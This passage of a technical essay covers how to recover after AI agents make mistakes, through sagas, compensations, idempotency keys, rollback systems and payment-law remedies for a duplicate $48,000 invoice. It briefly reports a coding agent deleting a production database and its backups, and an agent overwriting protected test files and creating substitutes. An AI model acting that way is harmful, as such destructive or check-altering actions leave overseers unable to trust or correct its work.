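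In the invoice example, the agent could have edited the supplier's record and notified the manager afterwards, provided the company had saved the old version and no outsider had seen the new one. The payment would have needed a person's approval because recovering it depends on other people. The manager had already approved it at 10:00, and would probably have done so again at 10:02, since nobody yet knew that the invoice was a duplicate. Postponing the irreversible step would have worked better. If the company had held approved payments until the end of the day, the clerk would have discovered the duplicate at 10:07, before the money left. The shipping order would have waited too, because the agent sent it in exchange for the payment.

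## Rolling back and compensating for completed steps

In the invoice example, nobody held the payment back, so by 10:07 the company had a chain of three completed steps to undo. The standard methods for undoing such a chain come from databases.

### From rollback to sagas

A database transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or none do. While it runs, the database keeps the old values and usually stops other users from using the unfinished changes. If a step fails, the database restores the old values, which is called a *rollback*. This works only until the transaction commits. When Waghmare and Sufi sent a rollback command after an update had committed, there was no open transaction left to roll back.

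Holding everything open until the last step finishes is impractical when the work takes hours or involves several companies. The purchasing agent can't lock the supplier's warehouse while a manager thinks about an invoice. Garcia-Molina and Salem's solution, the saga, lets each step commit separately and pairs it with a compensating step. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply the scheme to AI agents. If $T_i$ is a step, $C_i$ is its compensation and step $j$ fails, the saga runs

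$$T_1,\ T_2,\ \ldots,\ T_{j-1},\ C_{j-1},\ \ldots,\ C_2,\ C_1$$

The compensations run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. The disadvantage of a saga is that other people can see and use each step's result before the whole chain has finished.

### The invoice as a saga

The agent's three steps each have a plausible compensation. Suppose the company starts running them at 10:08.

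| Order | Step | Compensation | Result in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shipping order, 10:03 | Cancel the order | The warehouse's software refuses because loading has begun |
| 2 | Payment, 10:02 | Ask the supplier for a refund | The first request gets no reply |
| 3 | Entry in the accounts, 10:01 | Add a correcting entry | Succeeds, once the refund is settled |

The sequence of these steps matters. The supplier is unlikely to refund an order it is still shipping. If the company corrected its accounts first, they would show no trace of the invoice while $48,000 was still missing.

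Sending the cancellation again won't help, because the warehouse's software will keep rejecting it. Somebody has to call the warehouse, and the refund request should wait until that person confirms that the pallets are staying. A saga relies on every compensation eventually succeeding, but no software can guarantee this when another company controls the outcome.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) marks a failed compensation as unresolved and reports it to the operator. The pseudocode in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) stops at the first failed compensation and returns an error. In this example, a program that followed it would leave the refund and the accounts untouched until a person stepped in. Stopping is reasonable when the remaining compensations depend on the failed one, but causes needless delay when they don't.

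The refund request is different because the company doesn't know whether the supplier received it. A second request might produce a second refund, which the company would have to return. To prevent this, the company can make the request idempotent. Before the first attempt, its software creates a key that identifies the refund of this payment, stores it and sends it with every attempt. The supplier's system records the key with the refund. If the key arrives again, the system returns the earlier result without sending more money. If the supplier's system doesn't support such keys, the company has to find out whether the refund exists before asking again.

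### Retries after a restored checkpoint

An idempotency key prevents duplicate requests only if it stays the same between attempts, and agents can easily change it. Many agent frameworks let an operator return an agent to a saved checkpoint and resume from there. This restores the agent's earlier state but does not reverse any payments made since. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) describes an agent that sends $500 under a reference number it has just generated. The recipient's service then returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the payment, and the agent pays again under a new number. The bank's duplicate check compares reference numbers, so it treats the second payment as new.

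The researchers tested this with Claude Code running an open model, Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank. All ten runs with a restored checkpoint produced a duplicate, while none of the ten runs without one did. They also restored an agent to a point before it had used a single-use approval, so it held the approval again. Both attempts to reuse it succeeded when the receiving service checked only the approval's signature. When the service kept a list of used approvals, it rejected every attempt.

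Their proposed remedy, ACRFence, would log every irreversible call and, after a restore, have a small model compare each new call with the log. If only the reference number had changed, the agent would get the recorded result. If the recipient had changed, ACRFence would block the call until somebody explicitly started a new branch of work. The researchers have not built it, and they acknowledge that the model could misjudge a call or be deceived. A simpler protection for known payments is to generate the key in the harness and store it outside the checkpoint, so a restore cannot change it.

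Zheng, Yang and colleagues surveyed twelve agent frameworks and found none that ensures each external effect happens exactly once. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) follows up with a machine-checked specification of what resuming from a checkpoint should guarantee. It tests five frameworks against that specification and provides a fix for the component that saves and loads checkpoints.

### When every step succeeded

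A saga normally starts compensating when a step fails. In the invoice example, all three steps succeeded, so a saga program would have marked the work complete at 10:03. The clerk's discovery has to trigger the compensations from outside the program. In other cases, such a discovery might come months later.

By then, the time limit for a cheap cancellation may have passed, and other people may have used the results. For example, the saga has no compensating action for the cash forecast because the forecast was never one of its steps. The company therefore needs its dependency records as well as the saga's log.

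Compensation also requires that the necessary information still exist. For a travel booking, Chang and Geng list confirmation numbers, cancellation deadlines, prices and the links between bookings. A program that deletes these details when a task finishes can recover from a crash, but not from a forged certificate discovered after the task finishes. Atomix's automatic compensation covers only problems that appear before it commits a group of actions, because it then treats those already carried out as final.

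### Permission to clean up

The agent may no longer be allowed to run the compensations. The manager withdrew its permission at 10:07, and if a fence prevents further damage by rejecting every request made under that permission, it will also reject requests for cancellations and refunds.

The fence should not let an action through just because it is labeled "cleanup", since a compensation is a new action with its own effects. Canceling an order may incur a fee, and deleting a record may destroy someone else's work. An agent that has misunderstood what happened could do more damage while trying to fix it, and an attacker could disguise a harmful action as a repair.

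Cleanup therefore needs its own grant. In the invoice example, the grant could allow one cancellation of this shipping order and one request to return this $48,000, with a maximum fee and an expiry date. It would not allow new purchases. The receiving services should record that the grant has been used, so that restoring a checkpoint cannot make it usable again.

The company can issue the cleanup grant when it withdraws the original permission, or issue both at the start and let the cleanup grant stay valid after the withdrawal. The second option is useful at night, when no manager may be available, but it also lets the holder cancel good orders. It is safer to give an advance grant to a separate recovery program than to the agent. Before each compensation, that program should check that the original effect still exists and that nobody has already compensated for it.

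### What agent systems restore

Several research systems offer some form of rollback or compensation, but they restore very different things.

SagaLLM records, outside the model, what has happened, which steps depend on one another, and how to compensate for each. Chang and Geng tested it in March 2025 on four planning puzzles about a wedding and a Thanksgiving dinner. In one puzzle, a traffic alert arrives at 1:00 p.m. DeepSeek R1's revised plan had a driver set out for the airport at about that time, although he had already reached it at 12:40 under the original plan. A fixed record of completed steps should help prevent this kind of mistake. Chang and Geng write that only SagaLLM handled the alert correctly, but they also print a schedule from OpenAI's o1 that they call feasible. The puzzles also had no live bookings to undo, so they give little evidence about how well SagaLLM reverses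 real actions.

Perera and colleagues tested compensation more directly, using simulated tools. Their system, RAC, logs every tool call. When a call fails, a program outside the agent retries it, looks for an alternative and, if neither works, compensates for the completed steps. In the hardest test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the first two.

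| Method | Successes with Gemini 2.5 Flash | Successes with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Agent with recovery instructions | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| SagaLLM | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| RAC | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Three runs are too few to rank the methods, and Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code to run it. Still, the stronger model did not solve the problem. In these tests, RAC still relied on a model to work out which tool reverses which and what information the reversal needs. Developers can instead supply the pairs themselves, for example by marking "cancel flight" as the compensation for "book flight".

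Compensating too much is also a risk. In another test, without limits on time or tokens, SagaLLM kept revising its plan and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it stopped. RAC can compensate too little, because if it can't find a compensation for a tool, it assumes the tool has no side effects. It could therefore treat a sent email as though nothing had happened. It would be safer to assume the effect is still there and tell a person.

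*STRATUS* (Chen et al., 2025) uses undo to make experiments safer when agents repair cloud services. One agent tries a fix, and another can undo it if it makes the service worse, a principle called transactional no-regression. On two benchmarks, STRATUS's success rate at fixing faults was at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents. This is a good use of undo because a failed fix shouldn't prevent the next attempt, but the benchmarks don't test whether agents can recover money or messages that have reached outsiders.

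Atomix delays the effects that it can't undo. Suppose an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends a confirmation email. Atomix makes the bookings immediately but holds the email until the whole group is ready to commit. If the flight booking fails, it cancels the other bookings and discards the email. Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 emails that an agent should not have sent, for example because a later step failed or a plan changed.

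| Method | Invalid emails sent |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 of 500 |
| Saga | 400 of 500 |
| Restored checkpoint | 200 of 500 |
| Atomix | 0 of 500 |
| Atomix with the email labeled as reversible or otherwise misclassified | 300 of 500 |

Every method delivered all 500 valid emails. Two other methods that hold emails back also sent no invalid ones, so the benefit comes from waiting and is not unique to Atomix. The last row shows how much the results depend on correct labels. Atomix also cannot guarantee that two irreversible actions will either both happen or both not happen, since the second may fail after the first has been completed.

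In a separate test, Mohammadi and colleagues made tool calls fail at random 30% of the time during customer-service tasks. Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks without leftover or duplicate effects, restoring checkpoints finished 16, and the other methods finished at most 7%. Atomix therefore recovered from ordinary faults about as well as checkpoints did, and its advantage over them was in holding back irreversible effects.

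*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores both the agent's working history and the files in its workspace. When the agent gets stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note for its next attempt about what went wrong. On 82 engineering tasks, this raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. In another test, which continued 50 failed runs from the same point with and without rewinding, 30% succeeded with rewinding and 8% without it.

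When AgentRewind restored only the agent's history and left the files changed, success fell to 43.9%, lower than with no rewinding. This fits the earlier finding that agents do worse when their history doesn't match the world. AgentRewind can't undo network requests or anything else outside the workspace, so rewinding after a payment would create the same kind of mismatch unless the restored history included the payment.

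The table applies each system's design to the duplicate invoice at 10:07.

| System | What it can restore or prevent | Effect on the duplicate invoice |
|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | Runs a compensation for each recorded step | Could help if someone started the compensations; no step failed |
| RAC | Runs compensations from a log of tool calls | Could help if a check reported the false invoice as an error |
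| STRATUS | Undoes unsuccessful repairs to cloud services | None |
| Atomix | Cancels reversible steps and discards held ones before commit | Would stop a payment it was still holding, but not recover one already released |
| AgentRewind | Restores the agent's history and workspace files | Could restore a supplier record stored as a workspace file |
| ACRFence | Would prevent repeated effects after a restore | Could stop a restored agent from paying a second time |

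### The Revision Absorber

The systems above also have to decide how far back to go. When a user changes the instructions, Zhai and colleagues' Revision Absorber looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new ones, undoes that action and everything after it, and continues from there.

With DeepSeek-V3 as the agent, the Absorber discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run. Starting over discarded 11.41, or 14.6 times as many. The results were similar in quality, at 3.07 and 3.17 on a five-point scale.

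Much of this advantage comes from the timing of the new instructions, which arrived right after the first action they contradicted and so usually left only one step to discard. Zhai and colleagues also varied the timing in runs with a simulated model. When the instructions arrived after all the costly actions, the Absorber discarded 2.10 steps and a restart discarded 7.67, a ratio of about 3.7. This timing is closer to that of a company discovering a false invoice after the agent has finished. Although the Absorber discarded fewer steps, it used more tokens than a restart, about 137,000 per run compared with 117,000. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the Absorber's results scored 2.07, no better than the 2.08 for ignoring the new instructions.

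Zhai and colleagues also prove that the rule is optimal, but only among methods that choose one point and undo everything after it. If action $i$ is the earliest conflict, going back further can't reduce the cost, so the best point is just before $i$. The proof doesn't consider undoing some later actions and keeping others. Let $c_j\geq 0$ be the cost of undoing action $j$ and replacing any useful work it did. If $D$ contains only the conflicting actions and those that depend on them, then

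$$\sum_{j\in D} c_j \leq \sum_{j=i}^{n} c_j$$

Suppose an agent pays ten unrelated invoices and the first turns out to be a duplicate. If recovering each payment takes $50 of staff time, following the Absorber's rule costs $500, and the nine valid payments must then be sent again. Recovering only the duplicate costs $50. But selective compensation needs reliable records of which actions depend on which. Without them, undoing everything after the mistake may be safer when all the actions are easy to reverse, such as edits to private files.

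The rule can also undo too little. The Absorber skips reversible actions when it looks for the earliest conflict. In the invoice example, it would skip the 10:01 change to the supplier's record and stop at the 10:02 payment, leaving the false entry in place unless the agent noticed it later. The Absorber's pseudocode also undoes actions from earliest to latest, the opposite order from a saga, so it would try to recover the payment before canceling the shipment.

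### Keeping a colleague's later work

Exact restoration can do damage even when the system has identified which action to undo. In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi tested this with four versions of a text file. An agent edited the file, a colleague sometimes made a later edit, and the researchers then tried three ways to remove the agent's change. The results were the same for all four versions.

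| Colleague's later edit | Restore the saved file | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| In another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| On the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

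A three-way merge compares the original file, the agent's version and the current version to work out who changed what. When the agent and someone else have both changed the same line, a program can't determine what the result should be, so a person has to decide.

Undoing a change in Git, the version-control system, can remove someone else's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent make a commit, and a contributor then added another. The usual command for undoing the last commit removed the contributor's commit from the branch and kept the agent's, although the contributor's file remained on disk. Checking first that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this. If the agent's commit had completed a merge of two branches, the same command restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was in progress.

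In SQLite, a small database system, an agent created a table and a user later added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its starting state but also deleted the user's row. A test that compared only the starting and final states would have passed. When an agent has changed a value, it is safer to restore the old value only if the current one still equals what the agent wrote. In the tests, this preserved later changes to the same row and restored the old value when only other rows had changed.

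These were small tests with prepared files and databases, and none of the later edits happened during the recovery. They show that such losses can occur but not how often. After a recovery, a company should therefore check both that the mistake is gone and that everyone else's work is still there.

### Backups within the agent's reach

A saved copy is useful only if the mistake can't destroy it too. In the PocketOS incident of April 2026, the coding agent's deletion removed both the production database and the backups of the whole storage volume, so the database couldn't simply be restored from them.

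The obvious protection is to keep at least one copy that the agent's credentials can't delete. A hosting service can also delay permanent deletion for a few days, so that the first delete command only hides the data. Neither measure makes recovery complete. Restoring a database from last night's copy loses everything customers entered this morning, unless the company can reapply those changes from a separate log.

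### Whether the agent should repair its own mistake

The agent that caused a problem often knows most about what it did, but it may still believe whatever led to the mistake. If the purchasing agent still thinks the company owes the $48,000, it could see the refund arrive, conclude that the invoice is unpaid and pay it again.

In one AgentRewind test, GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a software library while leaving six deliberately damaged test files unchanged. Without rewinding, it used a wrong setting that overwrote the files, then created new damaged files to replace them. The library rejected the new files as it should, but their contents didn't match the originals. With rewinding, the agent made the same mistake but returned to the checkpoint just before it, which restored the original files, and finished the task correctly.

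This supports letting an agent start a rewind in a private workspace, where an independent test can check the result. In the AgentRewind experiments, the agent received feedback from the benchmark on which requirement it had failed, but an agent acting on a false invoice usually gets no such feedback.

In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) give the agent less control. The agent can request a rollback, but a separate reviewer decides whether to approve it. The reviewer also checks the work at intervals in case the agent has missed a problem. After a rollback, the agent keeps general lessons from the failed attempt but discards claims about the current state that are no longer true. The method raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points over the alternatives tested. But the reviewer is also a language model and reads the same history, so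 it may repeat the agent's mistake if that history still contains the false claim that caused it.

For effects outside the workspace, the agent can explain what it did and suggest repairs, but it shouldn't decide on its own that the repairs are correct. In the invoice example, a recovery program should take the payment and shipping details from the log, check them against the bank's and the warehouse's records, and use the cleanup grant to request the permitted compensations. A person should handle the warehouse's refusal to cancel. The purchasing agent should resume work only after someone has corrected its record of the invoice.

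## Getting money back after an agent has paid

The recovery program in the invoice example can send the supplier a request to return the $48,000, but the supplier may refuse or not answer. The company may have another way to recover the money, depending on how the agent paid.

Settlement finality is the legal term for the point after which a payment system will no longer undo a transfer on its own. Finality lets banks and sellers rely on the money, but it doesn't determine who is entitled to it. A company may have a good claim to the return of a final payment, but it still has to persuade the recipient to return the money or a court to order it.

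### Four ways to pay

In a card payment, the bank that issued the card first approves and reserves the amount, which is called authorization. The merchant then claims the money, which is called capture, and the banks settle with each other, usually within a few days. If the cardholder later disputes the payment, the issuing bank can take the money back from the merchant through a chargeback.

A wire transfer is a chain of payment orders. The company sends an order to its bank, and each bank sends its own order to the next until the recipient's bank pays the recipient. Instant payment systems complete these steps within seconds. EU rules, for example, require banks to deliver instant euro payments within ten seconds at any hour.

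Stablecoins are digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, such as one dollar. When an agent signs a stablecoin payment, it is recorded on a blockchain, which is a ledger shared by many computers. There is no bank in the middle that can reverse the payment. An agent can also pay stablecoins into escrow, where a program holds them until the seller delivers.

| Payment | Who can cancel, and until when | What remains afterwards |
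|---|---|---|
| Card | The merchant, until capture | A refund from the merchant, or a dispute through the issuing bank, often for up to 120 days |
| US bank wire | The sender, if the bank has a reasonable chance to act before it accepts the order | Cancellation with the banks' agreement, or a legal claim against the recipient |
| Instant payment | In practice nobody, once the bank has sent it | A request for return, which the recipient can usually refuse, or a legal claim |
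| Stablecoin, paid directly | In practice nobody, once the agent has handed over its signed payment | A voluntary refund, or a legal claim |
| Stablecoin, in escrow | The escrow's operator until capture, or the payer after the hold expires | A refund until a set date |

### Canceling a wire

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs wires and other commercial payment orders in the United States. All 50 states have adopted it in substantially identical form, according to *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a summary by the law firm Goodwin. New York's rule on cancellation is Section 4-A-211 (New York State Senate, *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order*, 2025). Since June 3, 2026, it has let a sender cancel "orally or in a record" instead of "orally, electronically, or in writing". The rest of the section is unchanged.

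The sender can cancel a payment order without the bank's consent if the notice gives the bank a reasonable opportunity to act before it accepts the order. The cancellation must also pass any security procedure the company and the bank have agreed on, unless the bank waives this. If only the agent has the credentials for that procedure, revoking its access could leave the company unable to send a valid cancellation.

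A bank in the middle of the chain accepts an order by carrying it out, so the time available to stop the order may be a few seconds or several hours. If the company's bank had queued the 10:02 payment until 10:30, a verified call at 10:07 would probably have stopped it. An order that no bank has accepted lapses at the close of the fifth business day after it was due.

After acceptance, the sender needs the bank's agreement, unless the rules of the payment system allow cancellation without it. The company's bank must also cancel the order it sent to the next bank. Once the recipient's bank has accepted, agreement is not enough. Cancellation then works only if the payment resulted from an unauthorized order, or from a sender's mistake of one of three kinds:

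- The order duplicates one the sender had already issued.
- The recipient was not entitled to any payment from the originator.
- The amount was more than the recipient was entitled to.

A payment system's own rules cannot remove this limit. The duplicate invoice seems to fit one of the three kinds of mistake that can support cancellation at this stage, since the company had already paid it and owed nothing more. But if the manager had instead withdrawn approval because plans changed, none of the three would apply, and the withdrawal alone could not support cancellation.

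The company might argue instead that the agent's order was unauthorized, but this would be difficult because the agent had permission at 10:02. Goodwin explains that the company is generally bound even by an order sent after it withdrew permission, if the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. An agent with valid credentials will normally pass that procedure.

If the banks cancel the payment, the supplier's bank can recover the money from the supplier only as far as the law of mistake and restitution allows. A person who receives money by mistake generally has to return it, but there are defenses. For example, a supplier that innocently spent money because of the payment may be able to keep some of it, which gives the company another reason to stop the truck quickly. The sender must also cover the bank's losses and expenses, including reasonable attorney's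 fees, from cancelling or trying to cancel a payment the bank has already accepted, unless the parties' agreement or the payment system's rules provide otherwise.

### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

Recovering money under the law of mistake can take years, as Citibank learned after a human error in 2020. The bank handled payments on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, and on August 11 it meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. Staff misconfigured the payment software, and although three people had reviewed the transaction, the bank sent nearly $900 million of its own money, enough to pay off the loan.

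Citibank noticed the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned it, but others kept about $500 million. In February 2021 a federal trial court let them keep it because Revlon owed them the money and they had not known of the mistake. An appeals court overturned the decision in September 2022. The loan wasn't due until 2023, and the court found that the lenders had enough warning signs that they should have asked about the payment.

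Citibank got a ruling in its favor more than two years after the mistake, although it had reacted within a day and could afford a long lawsuit. Revlon had filed for bankruptcy in the meantime, so if Citibank had lost, it could not have counted on getting the money from Revlon.

The lenders' defense could matter in an ordinary invoice dispute. The supplier is owed nothing on the duplicate invoice, but if the company were late in paying three other invoices, the supplier might argue that it took the $48,000 in good faith as payment for those.

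### When a consumer's agent has authority

Consumers have stronger rights than companies when someone takes their money without permission, but these rights help much less when a consumer's own agent makes a bad purchase.

In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. According to the law firm Goodwin, if a consumer gives an agent payment credentials, the law presumes that the agent's payments are authorized, even if it exceeds its instructions. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by another law firm, FBT Gibbons, gives the example of an agent that is asked to buy a replacement filter and buys the wrong one at double the price. The payment may not count as unauthorized, because the consumer had given the agent access to the account and defined its general task.

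To end this exposure, the consumer has to notify the bank that the agent no longer has authority. Disconnecting the agent in its own app may stop it from paying, but does not notify the bank. If a copy of the credentials still works, responsibility for the next payment depends on whether the consumer has notified the bank. A consumer should therefore do both and record the time.

Under Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, a payment is authorized if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin considers this definition broad enough to arguably cover an agent acting outside its instructions. But a cardholder can still dispute a purchase of goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed.

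| Event | Bank account under Regulation E | Credit card under Regulation Z |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays within its instructions | Authorized | Authorized |
| The agent buys outside its instructions | Presumed authorized | Arguably authorized |
| The agent pays after the consumer has notified the bank | Unauthorized | Probably unauthorized |
| The goods never arrive | Not a question of authorization; other rules may help | The consumer can dispute the purchase |

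These are lawyers' readings of rules written before AI agents existed. *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide by Chargeflow, a company that handles disputes for merchants, says that regulators have not yet applied the definitions to AI agents. Chargeflow also reports that in March 2026 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, asked the US consumer finance regulator to change Regulation E so that people who use an approved agent keep their right to have errors fixed.

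Instructions also leave things out, which is a harder problem. Goodwin describes an agent that books a connecting flight meeting every condition the user set, but the passenger has only one hour between flights to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition. Listing more conditions would not solve this, because nobody can anticipate every way a purchase might be useless.

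The European Union's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) also starts from the payer's consent. A payer generally cannot revoke an order once the bank has received it, but can withdraw consent to a series of future payments. Any later payment in the series is then unauthorized. The bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day.

PSD2 also lets payers ask for a refund within eight weeks if the merchant's side started the payment, the payer's authorization did not state an exact amount, and the charge was more than the payer could reasonably have expected. This could help someone whose agent overspent on a general shopping instruction. But if the agent approved the exact price at checkout, the merchant's bank could argue that the authorization did state an amount. PSD2 doesn't address agents, so it is unclear whether the refund right would apply.

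### Card network rules

The card networks run their own dispute systems in addition to these laws, and Visa has written rules for agents. According to Chargeflow, the October 24, 2026 edition of these rules makes a cardholder responsible for whatever a registered agent provider does, as if the cardholder had paid in person. The provider must get the cardholder's consent, attach an expiry date to the instructions, buy only within the cardholder's criteria and keep an order confirmation available for at least 120 days.

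These duties do not settle what happens if an agent breaks the cardholder's criteria. Its provider has then broken Visa's rules, but the cardholder is still responsible for the purchase. Visa has no separate dispute procedure for agents and does not explain how the issuing bank should weigh the new rule.

FBT Gibbons notes that Mastercard's public transaction rules do not mention agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay program gives registered agents special card credentials and records what the buyer intended. The company's public chargeback guide of May 2026 has no reason code for agents' mistakes, according to TinyFish's *The chargeback form has no box for this*.

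On both networks, the outcome depends largely on what the cardholder claims. If the cardholder claims fraud and the agent used a properly authenticated network credential, the issuing bank typically bears the loss. If the cardholder accepts that the agent acted for them but complains about the item, quantity or price, the merchant bears the loss unless it can show that the order matched the instructions and its own listing. Reshmi Suresh, who leads agentic commerce at the payment processor Worldpay, considers the fraud case reasonably well settled but, in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, finds no clear answer to who bears the loss when an agent misunderstands an instruction.

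American Express announced a different approach on April 14, 2026. It promised to protect cardholders from charges caused by an agent's error, which neither Visa's nor Mastercard's dispute rules do directly. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets these conditions:

- American Express must have issued the card in the United States.
- The agent must be registered with American Express and use its developer kit.
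- American Express must have received the purchase intent, a record of what the cardholder wanted that the cardholder has authenticated.
- The purchase must differ from that intent.
- The cardholder must first have started a return, where this is possible.

The cover would include the full price and other reasonable charges that the error caused. American Express may refuse claims about subjective wishes, such as a request for the "best" hotel. In May 2026 it still described the cover as a future product and had not published full terms. The cover wouldn't help with a mistake like the duplicate invoice, since the purchasing agent paid exactly what the manager had approved.

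OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa on November 13, 2026. The service, which is limited to some US subscribers, is meant to prevent such disputes. Chargeflow reports that the user approves each purchase with a biometric check, and that the approval covers only the merchant, items, amount and delivery details on the screen. If a key detail changes, the user must approve the purchase again. Under OpenAI's terms, others handle refunds and chargebacks unless the law requires OpenAI to act.

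### What an AP2 mandate proves

Many of these disputes depend on evidence of what the user approved. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides this evidence through mandates, signed records that nobody can alter unnoticed. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) describes version 0.2 of the protocol, released in April 2026.

The Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the user authorized a purchase, and the Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that the user authorized payment for it. Both contain the same digital fingerprint of a checkout that the merchant has signed, so nobody can attach the payment approval to a different cart.

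When the user is present, they approve the final cart and amount. If they want the agent to shop alone, they first sign open mandates that state their limits and name the agent's key. The agent then signs closed mandates for a particular purchase, and the merchant and payment companies check these against the limits.

Suppose a traveler asks for a quiet, refundable hotel room under $900. The open mandate records the dates and the price limit but not "quiet" or "refundable". The agent books a noisy, nonrefundable room for $850. The mandates prove that the traveler authorized a purchase within the recorded limits, but not that those limits captured what the traveler wanted.

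The mandates also do not cover the information an agent reads before signing. If a hotel's page falsely describes a room as refundable, the agent can produce a valid mandate for the wrong room. Aviv and colleagues conclude that valid signatures alone do not ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent. They built their own test system because no complete public deployment was available.

AP2 also leaves processing by card networks and issuing banks unchanged, so a mandate is evidence in a dispute but does not determine who pays. In the invoice example, a mandate would help the bank and the supplier by proving that the manager approved $48,000, but it would not show that the company owed the money.

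### Direct stablecoin payments and escrow

x402 is a protocol that lets an agent pay for something on the web with stablecoins. When the agent requests a web resource, the server replies with a price. The agent signs a payment and repeats the request, and a service called a facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain. In x402's basic scheme, named "exact", the payment is final once the blockchain has executed it. Any refund is a new payment that the seller chooses to make.

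Stablecoin payments have no equivalent of a card chargeback. FBT Gibbons notes that many issuers can freeze tokens or reverse transfers, but usually do so only when a court or law enforcement requests it. That makes this remedy impractical for small purchases, such as when a customer pays ten cents for a data file and receives the wrong one.

In 2025, Coinbase and Shopify published the Commerce Payments Protocol for larger purchases. It puts the money in an escrow contract, a blockchain program that can release the money only in defined ways. A company called the operator starts most of the steps. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) lists six operations.

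| Operation | Effect |
|---|---|
| Authorize | Moves the payer's money into escrow for a limited time |
| Capture | Pays the seller, minus any fee |
| Charge | Authorizes and captures in one step |
| Void | Lets the operator cancel the hold and return the money |
| Reclaim | Lets the payer take the money back after the hold has expired |
| Refund | Returns money after capture, until a set date |

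Reclaim protects the payer if the operator disappears, because the payer can use it without the operator's help. But the payer can't use it until the hold expires, so an agent that authorizes a payment and then loses its permission has to ask the operator for a void or wait.

### Three deadlines for a hotel room

Escrow still has a timing problem. A hotel usually holds a requested room for a limited time, as the escrow contract does with the money. If the hotel releases the room first, the traveler's money stays in escrow with no room to pay for. If the escrow expires first, the hotel may confirm a room for a traveler who can take the money back.

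The Agentic Settlement Protocol, a draft dated August 31, 2026, adds an earlier deadline for confirming the booking. Let $t_{\text{issue}}$ be that deadline, $t_h$ the moment when the escrow expires, and $t_e$ the moment when the hotel releases the room. The protocol requires

$$t_{\text{issue}} + M < t_h \leq t_e - \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the largest difference allowed between the clocks, and $M$ is the time needed to capture the money safely:

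$$M = T_s + T_i + T_f + \delta$$

The three delays are the operator's time to send the capture request ($T_s$), the blockchain's time to include it ($T_i$) and the time until the entry is final ($T_f$). The proposed settings are 60 seconds for $T_s$, 120 seconds for $T_i$ and 30 seconds for $\delta$, and $M$ comes to less than five minutes.

In an invented example, an agent books a $900 room, the hotel holds it until 18:00, and $M$ is rounded up to five minutes. The escrow must expire by 17:59:30. The confirmation deadline must then be before 17:54:30, so the software sets it to 17:54:00.

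| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:30:00 | The hotel holds the room, and the agent receives a signed offer with all the deadlines |
| 17:32:00 | The agent signs, and $900 moves into escrow |
| 17:40:00 | The hotel confirms the booking and returns a confirmation number |
| 17:41:00 | The operator captures the money, and the hotel gets paid |
| 17:54:00 | Last moment to confirm, if the hotel had not yet done so |
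| 17:59:30 | The traveler could reclaim the money, if the operator had not captured it |
| 18:00:00 | The hotel would release an unconfirmed room |

If the hotel's system doesn't answer until 17:55, the software that connects it to the protocol refuses to confirm the booking, even though the room is still on hold. The operator then voids the payment, or the traveler can reclaim it from 17:59:30 onward. The five-minute margin leaves enough time to capture the payment when a confirmation arrives just before the deadline.

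The margin is too short if the delays are longer than expected. Suppose the hotel confirms at 17:53 and the operator's servers then go down until 18:02. The traveler can then reclaim the $900, and the hotel has issued a booking without being paid. Mohammadkhani and colleagues require the operator to cover this loss by paying the hotel from its own pool.

After capture, the hotel's cancellation rules determine the refund. If the traveler cancels when the fee is $300, the operator refunds $600. The money comes first from the hotel's account in the system, then from reserves and delayed payments to the hotel, and last from the operator's pool. The operator has to limit how much it could owe for each seller and count offers toward that limit as soon as it makes them. Otherwise, a seller with $90,000 of exposure under a $100,000 limit could receive a hundred $1,000 bookings at once and reach $190,000.

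The confirmation proves that the operator's connecting software reported a booking, but not that the hotel will have a room. For travel, the draft suggests a challenge period of about 24 hours after the payment is captured. A guest who arrives three weeks later and finds no room would have missed that period, and would depend on the hotel's refund rules or on consumer law.

Escrow would have helped with the duplicate invoice, because the $48,000 would not have gone to the supplier at 10:02. At 10:07 the company could have asked the operator to void the payment. If the operator had refused, the company might have waited weeks for the payment to expire, since the protocol bases the expiry of an invoice payment on the invoice's due date.

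The draft presents a design but no measured results. Its three authors work for XDC AI, which would operate the first version, and they argue informally that the design is safe. They plan to test it by causing outages and duplicate requests. This is the right test because the five-minute margin depends on delays that nobody has yet measured in use.

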